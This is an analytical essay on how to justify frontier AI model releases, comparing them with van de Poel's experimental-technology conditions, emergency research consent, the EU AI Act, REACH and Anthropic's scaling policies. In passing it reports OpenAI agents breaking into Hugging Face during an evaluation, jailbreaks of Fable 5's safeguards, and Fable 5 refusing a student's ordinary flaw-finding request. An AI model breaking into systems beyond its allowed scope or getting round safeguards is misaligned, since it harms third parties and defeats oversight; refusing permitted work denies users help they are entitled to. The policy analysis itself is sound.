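In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass was. Nuclear power is a mixed case, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but need to store the waste for up to 10,000. A new frontier model is also mixed, because developers know a lot about how people used its predecessors but little about how people will use its new abilities.

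Van de Poel derived sixteen conditions for introducing a technology into society from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. The first condition is a necessity test, which requires that there be no other reasonable way to learn about the technology's risks and benefits. Developers must therefore exhaust options such as laboratory and field tests first.

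This condition applies to the knowledge a release would produce, not to its other benefits. A developer could not release a model publicly to learn something it could learn from a simulation or from use in a dozen vetted hospitals. The condition also implies that the developer should expose no more people than it needs to answer its question. Learning could therefore justify many small releases, but hardly ever a launch to hundreds of millions of people at once.

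The other fifteen conditions fall into six groups:

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Containment | Contain risks as far as reasonably possible; do not undermine society's resilience; make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |
| Gradual scaling | Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more; stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in to the technology |
| Monitoring | Monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; make clear who is responsible for what |
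| Ability to stop | Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment |
| Consent | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Fair distribution | Have reason to expect social benefits; share risks and benefits fairly; protect vulnerable people, leave them out or make sure they particularly benefit |

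Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a new model helps hospitals repair their software. It plans to give the model to its own staff, then to 12 hospitals, then to 100, and finally to the public.

The developer could contain the risk at the first 12 hospitals by letting the model work only on copies of their systems, so that a mistake could not shut down a ward. The hospitals should also keep engineers who can manage without the model. Publishing the weights would not meet this group of conditions.

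Scaling up deliberately means setting a question for each stage and waiting for the answer before moving to the next. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 12 days, which is probably too short to reveal harms that develop slowly. Lock-in is also hard to avoid. When Anthropic had to switch off its models in June, security executives protested within two days.

Monitoring requires the developer to record how hospitals use the model without exposing patients' data. Someone must also be responsible for checking that the monitoring works. Anthropic's logs for outside contractors were off for nearly a year before anyone noticed.

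The ability to stop is useful only if the developer will use it, so the developer should write down beforehand what would halt the next stage. Mollen doubts that finding a fault early will always lead to a repair, because engineers cannot redesign a language model in response to each fault as they might redesign a toaster. A hospital that rents access cannot change the model at all. OpenAI did improve its long-running model, which partly answers this doubt, but it controlled both the model and the trial.

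The conditions on consent are the hardest to satisfy. The hospitals can agree to take part and tell their patients, but they cannot ask a stranger whom a criminal might later attack with the model's help. Van de Poel argues against requiring everyone's individual consent to a new technology, because nobody can identify all the people it may affect, any one of them could veto it however large the benefits, and the information they would need may not exist. He instead requires approval by a democratically legitimate body. People must also be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice a few. Withdrawal is difficult to provide for AI, because a patient who refuses to use a chatbot is still exposed to the risk of an attack on her hospital.

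The developer should consider fair distribution when choosing hospitals, since those that cannot afford a security team may have more to gain than its best customers. Mollen warns that developers may be tempted instead to run trials where regulators are weak or people know little about the risks.

Van de Poel left out any requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because weighing them takes knowledge that nobody yet has. A release with a small expected benefit and a very large possible harm could therefore meet the benefit condition, and the other conditions would have to limit the damage. They can do this for a tool that might crash a hospital's computers, but they are much less reliable for a model that could help make a biological weapon, because a single user in the first stage of release might be enough to cause the harm.

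He describes the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. This is sensible for a philosopher, but a developer could nearly always claim to have a stronger reason. A regulator that adopted the conditions would have to say which ones nobody may override.

### Research on people who cannot consent

Medical researchers face a similar problem with patients who are unconscious, confused or very young. The EU's clinical trials law lets them enrol adults who cannot consent only if equally valid data cannot come from people who can consent or from other methods. A trial of a dementia drug may meet this test, but a trial of an ordinary painkiller would not.

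An AI developer could follow the same order. It can study consenting adults to learn how often a model invents facts. It may eventually have to study children, with their parents' consent, to learn how the model affects them, but only after it has learned what it can from adults. A public release exposes adults and children to the model at the same time.

US rules are stricter about risk. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, allows researchers to do without consent only if the risk is minimal, as Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains. This would exclude most trials in emergency medicine, so the FDA created what it called a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). The current text, section 50.24, is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An ethics committee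 must find that:

- the patients' lives are in danger, and available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- scientific evidence is necessary to determine whether the new treatment is safe and effective;
- the patients are too ill to consent, doctors must act before they can reach a representative, and nobody can identify eligible patients in advance;
- the treatment may benefit the patients directly, and animal and other early studies support this;
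- researchers could not practicably carry out the trial if they had to get everyone's consent.

A doctor with no other part in the trial must agree. The researchers must consult the communities where the trial will take place, publish the trial's plans and risks beforehand and its results afterwards, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must also keep trying to reach each patient's representative or relative. If an ethics committee refuses approval, the company must tell the FDA and every other committee that reviews a similar trial, so it cannot look for a more lenient one without disclosing the refusal.

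A trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme shows how the need for an experimental treatment can end partway through a study. Between 2003 and 2006, Northfield Laboratories ran the trial under this exception with about 720 badly injured patients. Ambulances usually had no blood, so the alternative on the way to hospital was saline. But patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it for up to 12 hours in hospitals that had blood. The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected that this part of the trial did not qualify for the exception, because a satisfactory treatment was available. About 13% of the PolyHeme group died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the control group, a difference that may have been due to chance.

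A hospital group with intruders in its network could meet most of the same criteria. Patients in intensive care cannot consent to the use of an unvalidated model, and nobody can identify in advance which patients the attack will endanger. Those patients would benefit directly if the model removed the intruders, and the developer could first test the model on a copy of the network. A public release would not meet the criteria, because the developer could ask most users for consent, and the strangers most at risk from misuse may get no direct benefit.

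Users' agreement to a company's terms of service would not resolve the ethical question either. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, researchers are always responsible for protecting participants, even those who have consented. The declaration also requires researchers to uphold its principles during public health emergencies, however urgently they need new knowledge.

### Equipoise and its counterpart for AI

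Many trials assign patients to treatments at random. A doctor who knows that one treatment is better should not leave the choice to chance, so on the usual view such trials require equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. If every doctor had to be perfectly undecided, one encouraging result could end a trial. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise should instead depend on whether the expert community is uncertain. On his view, a doctor who suspects that one treatment is better may still enrol patients as long as informed colleagues disagree, and the trial should be able to settle their disagreement.

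Experts disagree about whether particular AI models should be public. Such equipoise justifies a comparison, but releasing a model to everyone leaves the developer no comparison group. A programme that gave vetted applicants access in random order would be much closer to a medical trial. If 60 hospitals applied, the developer could choose 30 by lot to get access immediately and give the other 30 access after 90 days, then compare how many flaws each group repaired. This would show whether the model helps hospitals, but it would reveal little about whether the model helps attackers, who could use it against either group.

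Disagreement among experts is also a poor guide when the two possible mistakes differ greatly in size. Suppose half the experts think releasing a model now would save 100 lives compared with waiting, and the other half think it would cause 10,000 more deaths. The average of their estimates is a net loss of 4,950 lives. In most drug trials, by contrast, the worst outcome for a patient is death whichever treatment she gets.

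Equipoise also depends on experts who can examine the evidence and have no stake in the result. Before a release, many of the people who know a frontier model best work for the company that wants to sell it.

### Whether a product launch is research

A developer could reject the comparison by arguing that a product launch is not research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, whereas a company launching a model mainly wants customers. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes experiments in the standard scientific sense from non-experimental observation. In the same collection, Kroes argues that the usual idea of experimental control loses its meaning when the thing under study combines technology and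 society. Mollen cites other critics who think that calling new technologies social experiments makes the term too broad to be useful.

The critics may be right that "research" is the wrong word, and most launches do fall outside the law on human research. But the moral case for making a developer justify the risk to strangers doesn't depend on what the release is called. A developer that defends a release as necessary for learning should have a question to answer and a plan for collecting the evidence. Without them, learning is not a good reason for the release, and the developer must defend it by its other benefits.

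The developer could also object that it can't ask everyone exposed for consent. Emergency researchers can't either, but they still have to consult the community. Consultation gives nobody a veto, but it lets people raise objections while the researchers can still change the plan. It would mean very little for a public release, because the community would be most of the world. But the developer could meet the community for a trial in 12 hospitals, which would be mainly the hospitals' patients, staff and neighbours.

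The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed letting a group of people with similar interests and exposure consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replied that they did not make clear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity may be too strict, but a majority vote may no longer count as informed consent. A panel of patients and hospital engineers could still give useful advice, provided the developer published that advice with its own response.

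Independent reviewers could protect people whom the developer cannot consult. They would need to approve the plan for each stage, see the results as they arrived and have the power to stop the next stage. Mollen observes that university researchers generally work under clear ethical rules that often do not bind companies, so partners in a joint trial can leave the most questionable work to the company. Requiring independent review of every trial, whoever employs the researchers, would close this gap.

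Smaller trials make consultation and review more practical, which is another reason to do them first. They do not solve the problem of users misusing the model against strangers, whose main protection is a first stage with few users, strong safeguards and no way to copy the model.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already applies some of these ideas. It generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but not testing in real-world conditions.

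artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* contains the rules for testing high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox. The provider must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat this as approval, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The provider must also register the test. It may last no longer than necessary and at most six months, which the provider can extend by another six if it notifies the authority.

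Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* requires participants in testing to give free and informed consent beforehand. The EU AI Act also requires extra protection for vulnerable people, and providers must be able to reverse or disregard the tested system's decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* justifies these guarantees by citing the possible consequences of testing for individuals.

These rules cover many of van de Poel's conditions, but not his necessity test, because the provider does not have to show that laboratory tests could not have answered its question. Treating silence as approval also weakens the independent review. The act counts only people who take part in a test as its subjects, so a patient harmed by a criminal who misused a security tool would have had no right to refuse the test.

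The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the scope for testing in July. Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in vehicles, trains and aircraft, under a plan agreed between the provider and an authority. Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions but omits the one on reversing the system's decisions, presumably because the effects of a collision can't be reversed. The new provisions have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

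The July regulation also requires every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The EU's AI Office is allowed but not required to set up another for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. That sandbox could suit a staged release, because a developer would agree on a plan with the AI Office and test for a limited time before going to market.

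Under the AI Act, a company that wants to try an unassessed recruitment tool on 50 job applicants in real conditions must get their consent and an authority's approval, although the authority can approve by not responding. A developer can release a frontier model to the whole European public without either, though it must still evaluate the model's risks. The Act treats a public launch as the end of testing, but developers who say they must learn from use are still testing after the launch.

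## What counts as an available alternative to releasing a model

A developer that has to defend a release will usually argue that no alternative would achieve its aim. Whether this is true depends heavily on how the developer describes that aim. Only a release will do if the aim is to offer customers the most capable model, but if it is to help people fix security flaws in their software, alternatives such as an older model, access for approved users only, or money for more engineers might also work.

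### Stating an aim so that the test can fail

Canadian courts do not accept an aim that merely describes the chosen means. "Offer the most capable model" and "give everyone access to advanced AI" are both aims of this kind. If nothing other than the proposed release could satisfy an aim, even in principle, then the aim only describes the release.

A usable aim would specify who should benefit, what should change for them, by how much and by when. It would not mention the model or the form of access. For example, a developer's aim could be that maintainers of the 200 programs hospitals use most repair 850 serious flaws by 31 March. An older model might be enough to achieve this, so the proposed release could fail the test.

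The developer would also have to justify the target, because it could otherwise set one just above what the best alternative can achieve, as in the quarantine example. It should have to explain what would go wrong for hospitals if maintainers repaired slightly fewer flaws.

Whether an alternative seems adequate also depends on which benefit the developer measures. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations using a new model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months, and that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and repairing them. The most powerful model will nearly always look necessary if the aim is to find flaws, but a few hundred extra engineers might achieve as much if the aim is to repair them.

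A developer could fairly object that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and that public access might do a lot of good in total even if it is unnecessary for any one of them. But the alternative to a public release can also combine several measures. A developer could give the public a version that refuses dangerous requests and give vetted users the full version, roughly as Anthropic did in 2026.

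### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme of vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could have found them too. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

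Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

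Anthropic had described this arrangement in its 2023 policy as "tiered access". Vetted users could get a model with dangerous abilities if they had a beneficial use that "cannot be separated from dangerous capabilities", and if Anthropic could provide access safely and with enough oversight. The policy's example was biology that might help cancer researchers. This is a small necessity test, because a developer that can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones has no reason to provide both. They are hard to separate in cybersecurity, because someone repairing a flaw has to find it first and often has to prove that an attacker could use it.

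A developer comparing vetted access with public access should count the people whose software becomes safer, rather than the organisations that can use the model. When the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic's programme has 200 members, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations it expects will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. But it estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

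Vetted access has drawn criticism because the developer chooses who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes create a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A small security firm might struggle to compete with CrowdStrike, a large firm that had access to Mythos from the start. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its original group underrepresented power, water and healthcare. A hospital group left out in April had reason to complain about how Anthropic selected members, but a fairer or faster selection would resolve that complaint. Public access would also end the favouritism, but it would let criminals use the model too.

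On 2 June Anthropic wrote that opening Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require very strong safeguards, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The release was largely consistent with that statement, because Fable 5 was not supposed to give the public Mythos's cyber abilities. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, is quoted in teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* giving the example of a student who asks for help finding flaws in a piece of software. Fable 5 refuses and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic did not have a safeguard precise enough to let defenders work while stopping attackers, so it blocked work that either might do.

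Fable 5 was therefore no substitute for Glasswing, because defenders still needed vetted access and the public model was meant for other work. Together, the two versions make an unrestricted public release of Mythos very hard to justify, since they offer most of the same benefits at much lower risk. It is less clear that Fable 5 itself was necessary. The public already had Opus 4.8, so under the least dangerous alternative rule Anthropic would have had to explain what Fable 5 let people do that they could not do before, and why that mattered enough to justify releasing it.

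Anthropic has kept this division. In October it created three levels of vetted access for security teams and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

### Older, restricted and narrower systems

An older model is the easiest alternative to assess, because it already exists. If it is already public, using it for defence adds very little danger. The developer can compare the older and newer models by running them on the same code. The developer should spend the same amount on each, since ten attempts by a cheap model may find more vulnerabilities than a single attempt by an expensive one.

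Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did substantially better than Opus 4.6, its next-best model at the time, on CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting flaws. This is good evidence that the older model was not an equal alternative. The 10,000 flaws that partners found are weaker evidence, because an older model might have found many of them if somebody had searched the same code as hard. Claude Security, a scanning service that Anthropic sells, used Opus 4.8 in June, and a model that anyone could use helped find the PHP flaws of 2026.

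Removing or blocking dangerous abilities works well when most users don't need them. A novelist, for example, loses nothing if a model refuses to attack computer networks. But blocks can fail, as Fable 5's did in June. According to Wingrove and Metz, Anthropic responded that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Any estimate of a restricted version's expected harm must therefore account for the chance that someone gets around the restriction.

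A developer can also build a narrower system around the full model. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Claude Security on Mythos 5. Customers can have their code scanned and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs. That is plausible, though a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. The service is meant for code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to check when the code is open-source and anyone may copy it.

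Another option is a non-agentic system. An agentic system carries out a long series of steps by itself, for instance by running a program, reading the error and trying something else. A non-agentic one only answers questions, so attackers and defenders would both have to do more of the work themselves. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its agentic coding and reasoning, and reports that the model found nearly all the flaws described at the launch without human steering. A version that could only answer questions would probably find far fewer, but the developer should measure the difference before rejecting this option.

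Nobody could have chosen the scanning service with Mythos in April, because Anthropic had not built it. The judges in Catherine Lake's case disagreed about whether an alternative must already exist to count, and the same question applies to model releases. Counting only existing options would let a developer make its release necessary by not building anything safer, but no release would ever pass if every imaginable option counted. A sensible middle course is to count any option the developer could build in time to achieve its aim. Anthropic offered the scanning service about four and a half months after announcing Mythos Preview, so a similar service would count as an alternative if the aim had a deadline a year away, but not if the aim were to stop an attack already under way.

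### People without AI, and waiting

A developer should consider whether people could do the job without AI before asking which AI system to use. People are a weak alternative for finding some software flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it.

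People are a much better alternative for repairing flaws, which was the bottleneck by June. Anthropic's launch budget included up to $100 million in credits for using its model, up to 25 times as much as it included in cash for open-source security. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, so it could not simply have paid out the same amount in cash. Still, a developer that wants flaws repaired should have to show that more access to its model would achieve more than paying maintainers.

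A developer can always wait to release a model, and the earlier calculation of the harms and benefits of waiting applies here too. It can also give some people access before others. Under Glasswing, defenders used the model for two months while the public waited, which reduced both the harm from waiting and the risk of releasing. A developer that considers only immediate public access and keeping the model from everyone overlooks this option, which is the best alternative.

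### Internal use

A developer can sometimes achieve its aim without giving anyone else access. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and a group of flaws in Linux that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. They reported these to the maintainers, who fixed them. Internal use is therefore a real alternative to vetted access for open-source software, because anyone can read the code. It is less practical for a bank's private code, which the bank would have to hand over to the developer. The developer's staff time could also limit how much code gets checked.

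Internal use has its own dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule against public release would not have prevented this. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

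That reply is right. A developer that treats internal use as free of risk will make every release look worse by comparison than it is, and will overlook the safer option of not running the model until it can be controlled. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly accounted for the risks of internal use. For more dangerous models, it required the company to log internal use, keep the records for at least 30 days and watch for unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.

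Releasing a model does not remove the risks of internal use, because the developer's staff normally continue to use it. If they would use the model whether or not it is released, a release adds the risk from outside users to the existing risk from internal use. Keeping the model internal is then less dangerous than releasing it, even if internal use accounts for most of the total risk.

### How much worse an alternative may be

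Alternatives rarely work as well as the proposed release, so a necessity test has to specify how large a shortfall is acceptable. In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer wants to help maintainers repair serious flaws and has three options.

| Option | Flaws repaired | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 600 | 2 |
| Vetted access to a new model | 900 | 5 |
| Public release of the new model | 950 | 40 |

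Public release passes the strict version of the test because neither alternative reaches 950, even though public release has eight times the expected harm of vetted access.

Now suppose the test allows a tolerance of 10%. An alternative counts if it achieves at least 90% of the best option's repairs, or 0.9 × 950 = 855. Vetted access achieves 900 with much less harm, so public release fails the test. The older model achieves fewer than 855, so it does not rule out vetted access.

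The exact tolerance matters little in this case. Vetted access is preferred at any tolerance between about 5.3%, where 900 repairs become enough, and 36.8%, where 600 do. The extra harm per additional repair also favors vetted access. Moving from the older model to vetted access adds 3 units of harm for 300 more repairs, or 0.01 each. Moving from vetted access to public release adds 35 units for 50 more repairs, or 0.7 each, which is 70 times as much.

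A tolerance is also more realistic than strict equality, because nobody can predict repairs to within 5%. If the forecast for vetted access could easily be wrong by 100 repairs, the difference between 900 and 950 does not justify a public release.

But the rule needs a fixed reference point. Suppose the developer could also offer a scanning service that would lead to 820 repairs at a harm of 3. That is within 10% of the repairs from vetted access, so if the regulator compared only those two options, vetted access would fail. But 820 is almost 14% below the 950 repairs from the best option. A regulator that kept making such comparisons could accept a series of small losses until little of the aim was achieved. Measuring every option against the original 950 prevents this.

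A tolerance can also rule out a release that is worth making. If public release had an expected harm of 5.1 instead of 40, it would still fail, even though it would bring 50 more repairs for only 0.1 more units of harm. Lazar's test would allow it if each repair were worth at least 0.002 units. A regulator could avoid this by applying the tolerance only when the alternative would cut the expected harm by at least half.

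### A necessity test for dangerous chemicals

European chemicals law already applies a necessity test to products. The EU's REACH Regulation of 2006 lists substances of very high concern, including some that cause cancer. After a set date, nobody may sell or use a listed substance without authorisation from the European Commission.

Under REACH, a company can get authorisation in two ways. If it shows that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission must normally grant authorisation, even if a safer substance exists. If it cannot show this, Article 60(4) allows authorisation only when the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives. REACH therefore applies a safety threshold first, and considers necessity and weighs benefits against risk only for substances that fail it. The same order would suit frontier models. A developer would need to show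 that no safer alternative was suitable only if it had not validated its model.

The leading case concerned two bright, durable pigments containing lead and chromium, which companies used in road markings and in paint for steel bridges. DCC Maastricht applied to sell them for six uses. Two member states and Norway told the Commission that nobody used them for road markings on their territory. Sweden argued that it had managed without such paints for 30 years, according to ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021). The Commission still authorised all six uses in 2016, on condition that customers used the pigments only where nothing else would perform well enough. Customers had until the following June to explain why they needed the pigments.

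Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019. In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice dismissed the main part of the Commission's appeal and held that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available. The applicant does not have to prove this with absolute certainty, and the Commission may overlook negligible doubts. But if serious doubts remain after a proper investigation, the Commission must refuse the application.

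The judges also rejected the condition about customers, because it only repeated what the law already required. The Commission had in effect granted permission and left customers to find out whether it was justified. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it approved a public release "for tasks that no other model can perform" and left users to decide which tasks those were.

The Commission argued that the alternatives did not count because they performed slightly worse. The court replied that demanding no loss of performance at all would be "entirely contrary to the very purpose" of the law, which is to replace dangerous substances. Public release passed this strict version of the test in the example. The court did not say how much loss is acceptable, so the Commission must still decide that case by case.

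In 2023, a later judgment on chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing substance used in metal plating, required applicants to describe their aims more precisely. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains that a company must describe each use in enough detail for a meaningful analysis of alternatives, and must justify the function and level of performance it needs. Phrases such as "for demanding sectors" are too broad. If the company says its customers will not accept anything else, it needs strong evidence that they cannot tolerate a loss of performance. The Commission reviewed its pending applications and found 12 that did not meet these requirements. An AI developer that claimed its users needed "frontier performance" should have to meet the same requirements.

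REACH is more lenient about what is available. Under European Commission (2025), a decision on chromium trioxide, an alternative must be safer, available, and technically and economically feasible. The Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) excludes alternatives still in development, even at an advanced stage. If a suitable alternative exists in the EU but the applicant cannot afford it or make it work, the Commission may still grant authorisation. The applicant must then submit a substitution plan with a timetable for switching.

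A substitution plan would be a useful condition for releasing AI models. A developer could get permission for vetted access now if it promised to move most users to a scanning service within six months. But the exception for applicants who cannot afford the alternative would be dangerous. A company too poor to vet its customers could get permission for a public release that a richer company would be refused, even though the poorer company's release would be no safer.

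The Commission had rejected only a few of almost 200 applications by early 2021, according to *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission* (Hunter, 2021), an article for a campaign group. Some companies may have switched to safer substances instead of applying, so the low number of rejections does not prove that the test had no effect. However, the pigment case does suggest that the Commission was not applying the test strictly.

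Delays have weakened the test further. The Commission has three months to prepare a draft decision, but the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that it took 14.5 months on average. Companies that apply on time may keep using the substance while they wait. The Commission offered no clear plan for ending the delays, and the Ombudsman maintained her finding of maladministration.

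Because of this rule, a successful court challenge to a permission can leave a substance less restricted than before. When the General Court annulled the pigment decision, DCC Maastricht regained the right to sell while its application was pending, without the decision's limits on quantity. The higher court had to keep the annulled decision in force to preserve those limits. In the chromium trioxide case, the judges kept the annulled decision in force for only one year. The Commission had not replaced it by then, so from April 2024 companies could continue using the substance without the old permission's conditions.

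These problems will probably last for some time. The Commission abandoned its planned revision of REACH in April 2026 and no longer appears to be considering changes to the authorisation procedure, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

An AI rule should keep a model at its current, narrower form of release until the regulator decides whether to allow a wider one. This would give the developer a reason to supply good evidence quickly, but the regulator would have to be quick as well. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, so a 14.5-month delay would amount to a ban, because the model would be long out of date by the time the regulator decided.

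## Competitors' models as a reason to release

While a developer waits for a regulator or for its own test results, a competitor may release a similar model. Companies come closest to claiming necessity in their policies when they argue that holding back would therefore achieve nothing, or would make the world less safe, because somebody less careful would go ahead anyway. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes a version of this argument from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Anthropic wrote that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

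The argument depends on marginal risk, the expected harm that a release adds. This is H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the expected harm with the release and H₀ is the expected harm without it. A model might cause an expected harm of 40 if it were the only one of its kind, but add only 3 if attackers could already use several others like it.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) compared the danger of its models with what people could already do using tools such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic could lower a model's rating if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it said in footnote 5 that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not count information that was easier to find only because of other companies' language models. The policy's only exception concerning competitors was for an extreme emergency.

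The second version, in October 2024, had another footnote that went further. Williams and Freund call it an "escape clause" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI. Under this footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to urge the US government to regulate. The main text still sounded unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

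Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued, in reasoning that also appears in the July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the commitment because of a forecast rather than existing pressure from a competitor.

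The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. For example, Anthropic plans to apply at least its existing protections to more kinds of request for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Only the industry recommendation includes security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

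Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a lot because Anthropic expects to often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

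The risk reports that replaced the old promise appear every three to six months. Anthropic has more to explain in them if it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and it defends going ahead partly on marginal risk. It must then describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how this comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
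- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These rules date from February and remain in version 3.4, which doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major.

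Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. This safeguard matters because a developer that reported only marginal risk could make each release look harmless even if the industry as a whole were very dangerous.

### The promises in Appendix A

Appendix A describes three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic must do. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

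| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can |
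| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two scenarios do not commit Anthropic to delay if several developers are close together and even one of them cannot show that its models are safe. That is the most dangerous kind of race, and probably the present one. OpenAI has released a model that it rates "Critical" for cyber capability, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it is far ahead. OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's systems in July, so Anthropic would struggle to show that all its competitors have the risk contained. In cases the table does not cover, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

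*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or when they would arrive, so outsiders cannot tell whether a highly capable model is imminent.

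### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements for a type of risk if another developer builds or releases a model at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level for that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

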